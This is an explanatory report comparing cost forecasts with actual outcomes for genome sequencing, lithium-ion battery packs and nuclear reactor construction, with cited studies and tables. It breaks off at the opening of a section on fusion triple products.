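The goal of a $1,000 genome dates from an NHGRI retreat in December 2001, when sequencing a genome cost about $95 million by the institute's estimate. In January 2014, Illumina announced that its HiSeq X Ten had reached the goal (Illumina, 2014). Its figure included 30 readings of each base, DNA extraction and preparation, machine depreciation, and estimated labour.

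It sold the machines only in sets of ten or more, at $1 million each. Genetic Literacy Project's *The $1000 human genome* gives the company's breakdown, which assumes that the ten machines together sequence 18,000 genomes a year:

- chemicals: $797
- machines: $137
- staff: up to $65

The machine figure matches $10 million spread over about four years at full capacity. A laboratory that bought the set and sequenced only 1,800 genomes a year would pay about $1,390 a genome for the machines and more than $2,200 in total. Even at full capacity, the sum left out the cost of analysis. It also left out overheads such as electricity, as Dark Daily, a trade publication for clinical laboratories, pointed out.

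In the month of the announcement, sequencing a genome cost NHGRI's laboratories $4,008, far more than the announced price. The cost stayed near or above that level until April 2015, but by July 2015, with the new machines running, it was $1,363. It first fell below $1,000 in February 2019 and has stayed below since May of that year. Adjusted for inflation, the 2001 goal was worth about $1,340 by October 2015, and the recorded cost dipped below that in the same month.

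The $100 genome was a much weaker promise. In January 2017 Illumina (2017) launched its NovaSeq machines, at $850,000 and $985,000, under a headline about ushering in the $100 genome. But it said only that future systems based on the same design would reach that price "one day". It gave no date or number of machines, and the models on sale offered smaller laboratories a route to $1,000. Five years later Illumina introduced the NovaSeq X, which it expected to cut the cost to $200 from about $600, according to Genetic Literacy Project (2022). The company said one machine could sequence 20,000 genomes a year, more than the ten-machine set of 2014.

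### What a hospital pays

Doctors need an interpreted result, and paying people to interpret a genome is expensive. In 2011 sequencing one genome cost about $6,500, but the research analysis that followed could take months and cost more than $100,000. When Illumina announced the $1,000 genome, Katherine Tynan, a consultant to diagnostics companies, told Dark Daily (2014) that a clinical-grade genome might still cost as much as $10,000.

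Schwarze, Buchanan and colleagues (2019), in *The complete costs of genome sequencing*, worked out the full cost of sequencing at a National Health Service laboratory in Oxford, using 2016 prices. They listed all the equipment, consumables and staff time used, from the sample's arrival to the report and data storage, and added 20% for overheads. The laboratory used an Illumina HiSeq 4000 and handled 399 samples a year.

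A cancer case cost £6,841 for two genomes, one from the tumour and one from healthy tissue, or £3,420 (about $4,200) per genome. A rare-disease case cost £7,050 for three genomes, the patient's and both parents', or £2,350 (about $2,900) per genome. NHGRI's figure in late 2016 was $1,356 per genome.

Interpretation turned out to be a small part of the cost. Data analysis and reporting made up 16% of the cost before overheads for cancer and 12% for rare diseases, while the sequencing stage made up more than three quarters. These were fairly routine cases, however. The rare-disease figure excludes the open-ended search for new genes when the known ones don't explain the disease, and including that search raised the cost by about 8%.

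Chemicals and other consumables made up around 70% of the total cost. Raising the number of samples from 399 to 2,000 a year would have lowered the cost of a case by only 10% to 14%. To bring the cost of a rare-disease genome down to £447, the laboratory would have needed both that higher volume and a drop in the cost of consumables from £1,341 a genome to £33. Illumina sets the price of most of those supplies, and with around 80% of the world market in 2022, it could keep the price well above its costs.

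Full costs have come down too. Schwarze and colleagues cite two Canadian studies of genome sequencing for autism. The estimated cost was $4,346 per patient on an older Illumina machine and $1,696 per genome, for a family of three, on the HiSeq X. The studies had different designs, so the newer machine explains only part of the drop in cost.

### Why the forecast counts as largely fulfilled

The institute that set the 2001 sequencing goal recorded the result in its own accounts, which included labour, machines and overheads at working laboratories. Illumina's announcement was a best case for one very large customer, but real laboratories came within 40% of the announced cost in eighteen months. Anyone who took the announcement to mean a $1,000 diagnosis underestimated the cost more than eightfold at a hospital like Oxford's, where a case took two or three genomes and cost about $8,400 to $8,700.

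The gap between NHGRI's figure and the full clinical cost of a genome matters a great deal to a health service, but it is small beside the fall in sequencing cost, which was about 70,000-fold between 2001 and late 2016. Using the full clinical cost for 2016 would still leave a fall of more than 20,000-fold, even with no clinical extras added to the 2001 figure. The forecasts that failed were extrapolations of past trends, and the one from 2007 predicted far too slow a fall. The $100 genome can't be scored in the same way, because Illumina never said when it would arrive.

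## Lithium-ion battery prices

Lithium-ion batteries went on sale in 1991, and the industry prices them per kilowatt-hour (kWh) of energy they store. *Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline* (Ziegler and Trancik, 2020) combined dozens of data series and found that the price of cells, the sealed units that hold the energy, had fallen by about 97% by 2018, from roughly $7,500 per kWh to about $180 in 2018 dollars. Between 1992 and 2016 the price fell by an average of 13% a year.

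Carmakers need packs, which are sets of cells wired together with a casing, cooling and electronics. The research firm BloombergNEF, or BNEF, has tracked pack prices since 2010:

| Year | Average pack price per kWh |
|---|---|
| 2010 | $1,160 |
| 2015 | $384 |
| 2020 | $137 |
| 2021 | $132 |
| 2022 | $151 |
| 2023 | $139 |
| 2024 | $115 |
| 2025 | $108 |
| 2026 | $117 |

At the 2010 price, a 60 kWh pack for a family car would have cost about $70,000.

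The first three figures are in roughly 2020 dollars, and the rest are in the dollars of their own year. BNEF adjusts the series for inflation in each survey, so the 2010 price is now $1,474 and last year's $108 is now $111. The 2026 rise is therefore 5% after inflation, compared with 8% using the originally published figures. The price is still 92% below its 2010 level in real terms, according to EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026).

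The only earlier rise came in 2022, when raw materials, above all lithium, became much more expensive. Prices of cells without nickel or cobalt also rose, by 27%, Energy-Storage.news reported in *Lithium battery pack prices go up for first time*. BNEF expected new mines and refineries to take a while to open and forecast $152 for 2023, but the price fell to $139.

BNEF's forecast for 2026, by contrast, was too low. In December 2025 it expected prices to fall 3% to $105, according to EVXL's *Global EV Battery Prices to Drop 3% in 2026, BloombergNEF Forecasts* (2025). Demand for batteries that store grid electricity then exceeded expectations, especially in China, while materials became more expensive, China changed its battery taxes and the United States imposed tariffs. BNEF expects prices to fall again in 2027. Its head of battery supply chain research, Evelina Stoikou, told Kothari in *EV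 And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time* that such shocks typically aren't enough to change the path of prices over five or ten years.

That may be right, but the decline in prices had already slowed, from about 19% a year between 2015 and 2020 to about 6% a year after inflation between 2020 and 2026.

### Cell, pack and chemistry

The single yearly average covers products with very different prices. Joule Post's *Battery Pack Prices 2026 Rise 5% to US$117 per kWh* (2026) and Kothari give these figures from the latest survey:

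| Product | 2026 price per kWh |
|---|---|
| Average pack, all uses | $117 |
| Electric-car pack | $104 |
| Electric-car cell | $78 |
| Iron-phosphate pack | $88 |
| Iron-phosphate cell | $58 |
| Rack for stationary storage | $89 |
| Pack for buses and commercial vehicles, outside China | $207 |

A forecaster who compares a pack price with a cell price can mistake the difference for a 25% fall in price. The average pack price is also higher than the price of either a car pack or a storage rack, because packs for smaller markets such as buses cost much more. Packs average $88 per kWh in China and $145 in North America. Tesla's Megapack 3, a finished storage unit, sells for about $278 per kWh before installation, compared with $89 for a storage rack, which lacks the Megapack's inverter and controls.

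Chemistry refers mainly to the cathode, the electrode that contains most of the expensive metals. The two main types for cars are nickel-manganese-cobalt (NMC) and lithium iron phosphate (LFP). NMC stores more energy in the same space, but LFP needs no nickel or cobalt and is now the cheapest type in the survey.

### Counting energy density

Before Ziegler and Trancik, published learning rates for lithium-ion cells ranged from 14% to 30%. Extrapolating the price records behind those studies gave dates from 2009 to 2027 for reaching $75 per kWh. Much of the disagreement came from the choice of years. When Ziegler and Trancik calculated a learning rate for every period of at least seven years between 1991 and 2016, the results covered nearly all the published rates. Some earlier studies also had not adjusted prices for inflation, or had compared the price of one cell shape with the output of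 all shapes.

Their own estimate was 20% for all cells and 24% for cylindrical ones. Both rates measure price per kWh, so they don't reflect that cells were getting smaller for the same energy. The best commercial cells stored about 200 watt-hours per litre in 1991 and more than 700 in 2018. Phone makers paid for that improvement. Ziegler told MIT News that cheaper batteries existed when lithium-ion caught on, and that people chose it because it made portable devices practical.

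To account for energy density, Ziegler and Trancik divided the price per kWh by it, so a cell that stores twice as much energy per litre at the same price per kWh counts as half the price. This raises the learning rate to 27% for all cells and 31% for cylindrical ones, and the adjusted price falls 17% a year instead of 13%. From 1992 to 2016, a roughly 29-fold improvement becomes a 90-fold one.

The adjustment for energy density depends on a guess about what buyers value. Lacking survey data, Ziegler and Trancik gave energy density the same weight as price. They also combined each year's average price with the energy density of nearly the best cells that year. The direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

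They also concluded that batteries for stationary storage might get cheaper faster, because part of manufacturers' progress had gone into making cells smaller and lighter, which matters less for storage. In 2025 the price of stationary packs fell by 45% to $70 per kWh, making them the cheapest kind for the first time, according to BNEF figures reported by ESS News.

### Forecasts that were too high

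Nykvist and Nilsson (2015), in *Rapidly falling costs of battery packs for electric vehicles*, reviewed 85 cost estimates for car packs, 53 of them unique. The industry average cost fell from above $1,000 per kWh in 2007 to about $410 in 2014, when the leading carmakers were paying about $300. Costs in 2014 were probably already below the average projection for 2020.

Nykvist and Nilsson still underestimated the decline. They suspected that part of the industry's 14% yearly fall only corrected earlier overestimates, and thought the market leaders' rate of 8% was a better guide, though it rested on 15 data points and had a margin of error of 8 points either way. They projected about $230 for 2017 or 2018, which was close. But a fall of 8% a year from $300 gives $182 for 2020, a third above BNEF's average. Continued to 2026, it gives about $155 in today's money, while the average car pack costs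 $104. That is within a factor of two, so the 8% rate would have held up as a long-range forecast, though it was too slow.

Their learning rate of 6% to 9% deserves less trust. The raw costs were too scattered to use, so they fitted the curve to their own smoothed trend. Two smooth series that both change steadily nearly always fit each other well, which is why the R² was 0.99.

The most optimistic outside forecast found was from the consultancy McKinsey, which said in 2012 that packs could reach $200 per kilowatt-hour by 2020 and $160 by 2025. Adjusted for inflation, the 2025 forecast was about double the actual price.

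*Battery cost forecasting* (Mauler, Duffner and colleagues, 2021) later gathered 53 studies with original forecasts. Most of the learning-curve forecasts for years up to 2020 were higher than the prices BNEF recorded for those years. The early studies often used a starting price that was too high and a learning rate that was too low. Studies published after 2015 used learning rates of 16% to 24%, partly because they could include the steep price falls of those years.

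Expert surveys did no better. One survey, published in 2017, questioned twelve people from industry and consulting. Their average estimate for 2018 was around $400, at a time when packs cost $200 to $300. More than half of them felt uncomfortable answering questions about manufacturing. Mauler and colleagues suspect that such surveys underestimated how far costs could fall because they included too few manufacturing specialists. Another group averaged forecasts from twenty publications after discarding the three lowest, and the resulting forecast was among the most pessimistic.

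Two of the more accurate studies averaged earlier forecasts, including BNEF's own, so their closeness to BNEF's later prices is weaker evidence of skill than it seems.

### The material-cost floor

A battery can't for long cost less than the materials in it. Hsieh, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning only buys you so much*, built that cost floor into a forecast for NMC packs. They split the price into layers and let each one shrink only towards the layer beneath it:

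materials = (materials₀ − minerals₀) · x^(−b₁) + minerals

pack price = (pack₀ − materials₀) · x^(−b₂) + materials

Here x is cumulative production relative to the start, and the subscript 0 marks starting values. "Minerals" means the cost of the lithium, nickel and cobalt, and "materials" means the cost of the battery material that factories make from them. The learning rate was 3.5% for making the materials and 16.5% for making the pack.

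Suppose a pack costs $200, including $50 of materials whose price stays constant. After ten doublings of production, a learning curve that cuts the whole cost by 16.5% per doubling gives $33, which is less than the cost of the materials. If the curve applies only to the other $150, the pack costs $75.

Hsieh and colleagues had good reason to object to the ordinary learning curves. With their production figures, two published models gave 2030 prices of $33 and $46 per kWh, less than the team expected the materials alone to cost. They forecast $124 in 2017 dollars, made up of about $40 for minerals, $26 for processing them and $58 for everything else, with a range of $93 to $140 depending on metal prices. They concluded that NMC packs were unlikely to reach $100, the price at which electric cars were expected to compete with petrol cars without subsidies.

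Adjusted for inflation, BNEF's average price for all packs fell below that $124 in 2021, rose just above it in 2022, and has stayed below it since 2023. The model projected $143 for 2025, but the average was about $82 in the same dollars.

Battery chemistry explains part of the gap. Hsieh and colleagues modelled only NMC because they thought Chinese manufacturers were switching from LFP to NMC for its higher energy density. They cited a report that BYD, a large Chinese carmaker, would use NMC in all its passenger cars. BYD went back to LFP in 2020 with a pack design that wasted less space, and other carmakers followed. BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025) lists the shift to LFP among the reasons for that year's fall, alongside excess factory capacity and intense competition.

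Hsieh and colleagues did say that a cheaper chemistry would lower the floor, but they looked for one mainly among cells still in development, such as lithium-sulphur, although LFP was already on sale. Engineering cost estimates of the time were also misleading. In the studies Mauler and colleagues collected, LFP packs averaged $222 per kWh, against $145 for the NMC type with the most nickel, though some of the LFP estimates were older.

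Chemistry doesn't explain all of the miss, because NMC packs also seem to have fallen below the forecast price. If the two types split the car market evenly, the 2026 averages imply a price of about $120 for an NMC pack, or $90 in 2017 dollars. The forecast was also wrong about cobalt. It had the price rising by $13.30 per kilogram every year from about $25 in 2016, which would take it past $200 by 2030. Cobalt passed $90 in March 2018, while Hsieh and colleagues were working on the paper, but was back near $30 a year later. With metals held at their 2016 prices, the model gave a pack price of $93 for 2030, a case they called "quite unlikely".

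The structure of the calculation was sound, but the floor depended on a commodity forecast and on carmakers keeping the same cathode. The ordinary learning curve that the paper rejected gave $77 for 2030, or about $104 in 2026 dollars, which is what the average car pack costs now.

Materials still affect the price, as 2022 and 2026 both showed, but the lower limit they set is far below Hsieh and colleagues' estimate. According to McKerracher, who heads clean transport research at BNEF, the lowest cell price in its 2025 survey was $36 per kWh. That is less than half of what Hsieh and colleagues expected the materials alone to cost in 2030, though some sellers may have been making little or no profit because so many factories were competing for orders.

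### Tesla's plan for a 56% cut

In September 2020 Tesla presented a plan to lower its battery cost per kWh by 56%. It added up savings from five changes:

- a cheaper, faster factory: 18 points
- a larger cell: 14 points
- a new cathode: 12 points
- building the cells into the car's structure: 7 points
- a silicon anode: 5 points

Part of the saving comes from the car's structure rather than the cell, though people often describe all of it as a cut in cell cost. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the full benefit would take about three years and would make a $25,000 car possible.

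That deadline passed in 2023 without the car, and in October 2024 Musk called a regular model at that price pointless. Tesla's large cell did reach production, but outsiders could never test the forecast of a 56% cut because Tesla doesn't publish what its batteries cost. As a rough comparison, a 56% cut from the 2020 industry average would mean about $75 per kWh in 2026 dollars, and the average car pack costs $104. By late 2026 Kothari was listing Tesla among the companies that had cut their output of car batteries in the United States to make more for storage.

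### Solid-state and lithium-air cells

A solid-state cell replaces the liquid between the electrodes with a solid, which could allow a pure lithium anode and so a higher energy density. Carmakers have repeatedly pushed back their target dates for these batteries. In 2017 Toyota aimed to sell them by the early 2020s, but in 2023 its target was 2027 or 2028. Volkswagen said in 2018 that it wanted a production line by 2025.

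BNEF's December 2025 survey still listed solid-state batteries among emerging technologies. The prices Joule Post gives from the 2026 survey include sodium-ion cells for the first time, at $80 per kWh, but no solid-state cells. Toyota has missed its earlier dates for solid-state batteries, and its latest date hasn't arrived yet.

Cost forecasts for solid-state cells are engineering estimates that depend heavily on the price of the electrolyte. Mauler and colleagues describe a 2020 study that put solid-state cells with a sulphide electrolyte at $86 to $132 per kWh, against $107 to $119 for comparable lithium-ion cells. The sulphide cells would compete only if the electrolyte cost less than $60 a kilogram. Lithium-ion cells have kept getting cheaper. The average car cell now costs $78 per kWh which, without adjusting for inflation, is below the bottom of the solid-state range.

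Lithium-air cells would use oxygen from the air instead of a heavy cathode, so in theory they could be far lighter than lithium-ion cells. IBM started a project in 2009 to build a lithium-air battery that could power a car for 500 miles, and in 2012 its researchers hoped for commercial batteries around 2020. Nykvist and Nilsson called a breakthrough "still distant" in 2015, and Mauler and colleagues still described the technology as being at laboratory or pilot scale in 2021. As of 2026, no carmaker sells a car with a lithium-air battery.

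Mauler and colleagues found forecasts of pack costs below $70 per kWh for cells with lithium-metal anodes, a group that includes lithium-air and most solid-state designs. Ordinary LFP packs already cost $88 per kWh, or about $72 when adjusted for inflation to match the forecasts.

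## The cost of building nuclear plants

Batteries became cheaper faster than most forecasters expected. In the United States and Western Europe, by contrast, new nuclear reactors have generally cost more to build than earlier ones, while governments and manufacturers kept forecasting savings from experience. Fuel is cheap, so the price of nuclear electricity depends mostly on construction costs, which the industry quotes per kilowatt (kW) of generating capacity. A large reactor has a capacity of about a million kilowatts, so at $5,000 per kW it costs about $5 billion.

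### Overnight cost and total cost

Builders borrow money for years before a plant sells any electricity. Total cost includes the interest on those loans, while overnight cost leaves it out, as if the plant were built in a single night. Suppose a plant has an overnight cost of $5,000 per kW, spread evenly over the construction period, and lenders charge 8% a year. Its total cost is about $6,100 per kW if construction takes five years, $7,500 if it takes ten and $9,400 if it takes fifteen. A curve of total costs therefore includes the interest added by delays, which a curve of overnight costs misses. But it also moves with interest rates, which have nothing to do with how well anyone builds.

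The choice between total and overnight cost, which excludes interest during construction, makes a large difference to the American record. In 1986 the US Energy Information Administration's *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs* put the total cost at about $700 per kW in 1982 dollars for plants begun in 1966 and 1967, and $3,100 for plants begun in 1974 and 1975. Overnight cost accounted for about $1,800 of the $2,400 rise. The agency pointed out that interest rates were below inflation in five of the years between 1971 and 1981, so delay cost less than it normally would.

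The rise looks far steeper without an adjustment for inflation. Multinational Monitor (1986) reported that a typical thousand-megawatt reactor then cost $3 billion, compared with $150 million to $200 million in the early 1970s. American costs rose more than fourfold after adjusting for inflation, or as much as twentyfold in unadjusted dollars.

### American estimates and results

In the 1960s it was reasonable to expect costs to fall. Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, finds that they fell rapidly until the late 1960s or the 1970s, depending on the country, and then rose just as rapidly. But some of the early American fall came from moving beyond demonstration reactors of a few dozen megawatts, and some came from "turnkey" contracts, signed between 1964 and 1967, in which manufacturers promised a finished plant at a fixed price. General Electric and Westinghouse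 lost heavily on those contracts, so the prices were a poor guide to what the plants cost to build.

Utilities' estimates then fell further below actual costs. *The vexing history of nuclear reactor costs*, an account by the campaign group WISE International based on government data, reports that reactors begun in 1966 and 1967 cost twice their original estimates. Utilities forecast slightly higher costs for reactors begun in the next two years, but those reactors cost more than three times the 1966–67 forecast. For plants begun after 1970, overnight costs exceeded estimates by an average of 241%, reaching about 3.4 times the estimates, according to *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020).

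Slow construction helps explain why the estimates did not catch up with actual costs. Early plants took about eight years to build and later ones more than eleven, so a utility that began work in 1972 knew the final costs of few of the large reactors begun after 1966. By contrast, solar and battery forecasters got new prices every year.

Utilities also misjudged what made plants expensive. The Energy Information Administration found that construction time was one of the best predictors of a finished plant's overnight cost, but the utilities' estimates showed no such link. The agency thought that the things that lengthened projects, such as design changes, new safety rules and slow work, also made them expensive. Larger plants would have been cheaper per kW if they had taken no longer to build, but they took longer, and the extra time added more to the cost than the larger size saved.

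Eash-Gates and colleagues calculated a learning rate of −115% from 107 American plants, meaning cost more than doubled with each doubling of total capacity. An international group that plans advanced reactors assumes in its guidelines that cost falls 6% per doubling once builders have completed 8 gigawatts of a design. Over three doublings, cost would fall 17% at the guideline rate and rise tenfold at the American rate.

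Forecasters could defend the guideline by arguing that the industry average mixes many designs, and that repeating one design would still save money. Eash-Gates and colleagues tested this on all four American designs that had passed 8 gigawatts. Costs rose in every one, and in three of the four the first plant was the cheapest. (Plants of one design still differed in other ways, which may account for some of the rise.)

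Economists call a rising cost curve like this "negative learning", but the name implies that building more plants raised costs, which the data can't establish. A time trend would fit the data about as well, as with falling costs.

### France

*The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* (Grubler, 2010) found that France's costs per kW rose about 3.5-fold between the reactors of 1974 and those finished after 1990. France had seemed the country best placed to learn to build reactors cheaply, because a single state utility, EDF, ordered 58 of them in a few standard sizes under stable rules. EDF had not published the cost of each plant, so Grubler estimated it from the company's annual investment reports.

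In 2012 the Cour des Comptes, the national audit office, published construction costs for the whole fleet. Grubler's figures turned out to be about right for the early reactors and too high for the late ones. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power*, used the new data and found that costs rose 1.5 times between the first plant and the last. The estimated yearly increase dropped from 9% to under 4%.

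The 1.5 depends on the final plant, Civaux, which cost €1,251 per kW in 2010 euros. Chooz, finished two years earlier to the same design, cost €1,635, almost twice as much as the first plant. The auditors' figures, which cover reactors in pairs, show a pattern that a single ratio misses. Where several pairs of one type were finished in the same year, the table gives their average:

| Reactor type | Capacity | Earliest, per kW | Latest, per kW |
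|---|---|---|---|
| CP0 | 900 MW | €836 | €893 |
| CP1 | 900 MW | €1,076 | €1,093 |
| CP2 | 900 MW | €1,120 | €978 |
| P4 | 1,300 MW | €1,531 | €1,287 |
| P'4 | 1,300 MW | €1,358 | €1,305 |
| N4 | 1,450 MW | €1,635 | €1,251 |

In each of the last four types, the latest pair cost between 4% and 23% less than the earliest. Each time EDF moved to a new type, the cost jumped. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque also conclude that experience with one type lowered costs, but larger and more complex designs raised them by more.

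Their statistical evidence for this is fairly weak. They had only 29 pairs of reactors, and size, construction time and total experience all rose together. An ordinary regression found no significant effects, so they combined the overlapping variables and estimated the effects from the combinations. On those estimates, each extra reactor of the same type lowered cost by about 0.6% and each one in the same size class by 0.5%, while each extra reactor of any kind raised it by 1.2%. Another copy of an existing design adds to all three counts, so its net effect on cost is close to zero. Standardisation may have held French costs steady, but it did not lower them at anything like the learning rate seen in solar.

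### Does nuclear power have to get more expensive?

Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus argued in 2016 that researchers had studied too few countries. They collected overnight costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all those ever built. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* summarises the results. Lovering and Nordhaus worked at the institute, a think-tank that favours nuclear power. The United States was an outlier. Costs rose much more slowly elsewhere, and in South Korea they fell. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus concluded that rising cost is not inherent in the technology.

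South Korea skipped the demonstration stage, imported large foreign reactors and later developed its own design. One utility designs, builds, owns and runs the plants. According to *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, by the American think-tank AEI, the cost of building Korean plants fell from $3,527 per kW in 1972 to $1,690 in 1997 and then rose again.

Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, objected to almost every part of this. Their main complaints were:

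- Overnight cost leaves out interest, which is a large part of the bill for a project that takes a decade.
- The early American fall comes from small demonstration reactors and turnkey plants, which reveal little about thousand-megawatt reactors.
- The French audit figures leave out €10 billion of engineering, labour and start-up costs. With these and EDF's own figure for interest, the fleet cost €106 billion instead of €73 billion.
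- The Korean figures come from the country's nuclear utility, and nobody independent has audited them.
- Since the 1970s, costs have fallen over time only in South Korea, even on the data that Lovering and colleagues present.

Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017), in *Apples and oranges*, replied that interest rates and financing terms vary so much between countries and decades that including them would hide any trend in construction costs. Lovering told Reimers (2016), in *A Conversation with Jessica Lovering*, that American overnight costs rose even when corrected for longer construction times. She also denied choosing favourable data, noting that the paper shows rising costs in the United States, Germany, Canada and Japan. The institute has since published the data, which answers the complaint about secrecy but not the one about audits.

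The objection about interest matters most for American and European plants. Their construction times kept growing, so adding interest makes their costs rise more steeply. It matters less for South Korea, which has built faster than the global median since 1990. The French omissions would lower the whole cost curve, but would change its slope only if they were larger for some reactors than for others. The main weakness in the case for falling costs is therefore that the Korean figures are unaudited.

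Both sides reject a single worldwide learning rate. Koomey and colleagues write that each country has at best its own trend, shaped by its institutions and laws, and Lovering and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. A forecaster in 1975 who accepted that view would still have needed to know whether the United States would build plants the way South Korea did.

In *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) collected Chinese construction costs from public sources and found that they had halved by the early 2000s and stayed roughly level since. Over a longer period, costs rose about tenfold in the United States and at least twofold in France. Chinese builders now finish a reactor in five to six years. Liu and colleagues credit stable regulation, cheap state loans and, above all, the replacement of imported parts with Chinese ones. Some Chinese parts,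 such as pumps and tubes, cost half as much as the imports.

A country can switch to local suppliers only once. China built about 30 reactors to two domestic designs after 2005 and had 58 reactors in operation by 2024, but its cost per kW barely changed during that expansion, which implies a learning rate near zero. That is far better than the American record, but it gives little support to forecasts that assume costs fall with each doubling of cumulative capacity. Independent checks of China's costs are also scarce.

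### Where the extra money went

To find out why American costs had risen, Eash-Gates and colleagues first split the cost of a standard Westinghouse plant into 61 items and compared 1976 with 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision, temporary buildings and payroll taxes, made up 72% of the increase, although the reactor design had not changed. A government database from the time lists new safety rules, rework, constant design changes and low morale as causes, but not how much each contributed.

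To get shares, they turned to the containment building, the steel and concrete shell that keeps radioactive material in during an accident. They modelled its direct cost for steel, reinforcing bars and concrete, using an equation that in simplified form is:

cost per watt = (volume of material / plant output) × (price of material + hourly wage / volume installed per hour)

The last term measures labour productivity. If workers install half as much concrete per hour, the labour cost of each cubic metre doubles. Eash-Gates and colleagues changed one variable at a time and weighted the results to estimate how much each variable had added to the cost.

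Between 1976 and 1987 the building's dimensions stayed the same, and its cost rose mainly because productivity fell. Workers installed about 40% less steel and 50% less concrete per hour. In interviews, workers said they were unproductive for three quarters of their scheduled hours, often because they were waiting for tools, materials or another crew.

Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor uses natural airflow to cool itself in an emergency. To make room for the air, its engineers separated the steel vessel from the concrete around it. Each layer then had to stand on its own, so the steel became five times thicker. The thicker steel was the largest single cause of the cost increase between 1987 and 2017, and that increase made up 80% of the total since 1976.

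Eash-Gates and colleagues then assigned each change to a broader cause. Deliberate research and redesign accounted for roughly 30% of the increase, and changes in on-site work for about 70%. Safety inspections and checks that directly interfered with the work contributed about 30 of those 70 percentage points. The remaining 40 or so came from worse performance that no regulation had directly required, such as poor scheduling and supply.

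Those shares are uncertain because the researchers had to decide which cause to assign each change to, and a slowdown in pouring concrete might belong to any of them. The shares also cover a building whose direct cost was only 3% to 4% of the plant's total in 1976 and 1987. The evidence on productivity is firmer because it can be compared with the rates in industry guidelines. At the AP1000 sites in Georgia and South Carolina, workers installed steel three to four times more slowly than those rates, and concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly.

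### Vogtle, Flamanville and NuScale

Cost estimates for the AP1000 rose before anyone in the United States started to build one. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque cite an overnight cost of $2,400 per kW from 2003, in 2010 dollars. By 2009, utilities applying for licences were quoting $3,650 to $5,100 per kW.

| Project | First estimate | Later estimate | Last figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vogtle, Georgia (two AP1000s) | $14 billion | $25 billion (2017) | $35 billion |
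| Flamanville 3, France | €3.3 billion | €6 billion (2011) | €13.2 billion |
| NuScale, Idaho (six small reactors) | $5.3 billion | none | $9.3 billion, then cancelled |

Vogtle took 11 years and cost 2.5 times its first estimate, according to *How China overtook the US in nuclear vitality*, though part of the difference is inflation. Customers in South Carolina fared worse because utilities there abandoned two unfinished AP1000 reactors in 2017 after spending $9 billion.

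The Flamanville 3 reactor was due in 2012 and first supplied the grid in December 2024. EDF puts its cost at €13.2 billion in 2015 euros, excluding interest, which is between three and four times the first estimate after inflation. In 2020 French auditors put the cost at €19.1 billion, including interest and other expenses. EDF now plans a simplified version of the reactor, the EPR2, and expects to save money by building it in series. *France's top audit body questions feasibility of EDF's nuclear plans* (pv magazine, 2025) reported that the EPR2 programme still had no final cost estimate in early 2025.

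NuScale, an American company, designed a 77-megawatt reactor to be built in factories. Its first customer, a group of small utilities based in Utah, planned to install six of the reactors at a federal laboratory in Idaho. In January 2023 the estimated cost rose from $5.3 billion to $9.3 billion, or about $20,000 per kW, which was more than Vogtle. The target price of electricity rose from $58 to $89 per megawatt-hour, even after new federal subsidies. The partners blamed steel prices and interest rates. That November, before construction had begun, they cancelled the project because too few utilities had signed up.

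### Forecasts for small reactors

Supporters of small reactors accept much of the history above. They propose moving the work from the building site to a factory, where costs might fall more like those of solar panels or batteries. The first units would be expensive, but each later one would be cheaper.

Engineers often assume that a plant's cost rises with its size to the power 0.6, which would make a 77-megawatt reactor cost nearly three times as much per kW as a 1,100-megawatt one. The number of small reactors a manufacturer would have to build to close that gap depends on the learning rate. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that published learning rates for nuclear power run from 1% to 10%, with small reactors at the upper end. A manufacturer would need about ten doublings, or a thousand reactors, at a 10% learning rate, but fewer than 30 reactors at 20%. Larger reactors in France cost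 more per kW than smaller ones, which suggests that the gap may be smaller, but no small reactor has a long enough cost record to settle the question.

Russia began supplying its grid from two small reactors on a floating plant in December 2019, and China has since put small reactors into service, but neither country has built enough of them to measure a learning rate. Forecasters therefore borrow a rate from other industries or ask experts for one, and they cannot test it against past small-reactor costs. The closest available test is the AP1000, whose builders also used large prefabricated modules. Steel work at its sites was no faster than on older plants, partly because crews still had to weld, pipe and wire the modules together.

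The assumption that later reactors will cost less than the first now also appears in budgets. In 2025 Ontario approved C$20.9 billion for four 300-megawatt reactors at Darlington, near Toronto. The first would cost C$6.1 billion, plus C$1.6 billion for facilities that all four would share. That leaves about C$4.4 billion for each of the other three, 28% less than the first. If the reactor costs, excluding the shared facilities, followed Wright's law, the learning rate would be about 20%. That is the usual figure for solar panels and twice the highest rate assumed in published nuclear studies. However, some of the saving is probably design and licensing work that the utility has to pay for only once.

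## Fusion power forecasts

Nobody has yet sold electricity from a fusion plant, which would join light atoms rather than split heavy ones as fission plants do. Forecasters have sixty years of costs for fission but no fusion prices to plot, so they extended a curve from physics that tracks how close experiments have come to releasing more energy than they take in.

### The triple product

Most fusion projects use two heavy forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium. Their nuclei repel each other and fuse readily only in a plasma, a gas so hot that its electrons have come loose. In 1955 the British engineer John Lawson worked out when such a plasma would give back more energy than it needs. The answer depends on its temperature and on its density multiplied by its confinement time, a measure of how slowly heat leaks out. Physicists call the required values the Lawson criteria. Multiplying all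 three quantities gives a single score:

triple product = density × temperature × confinement time

Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, compiled this score for decades of experiments. They brought the list up to date in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (2025). The best results with magnets come from tokamaks, doughnut-shaped machines that hold the plasma in a magnetic field:

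| Machine | Year | Temperature (million °C) | Density (10¹⁹ per m³) | Confinement time (seconds) | Triple product (T-3 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-3, Soviet Union | 1969 | 3 | 2 | 0.003 | 1 |
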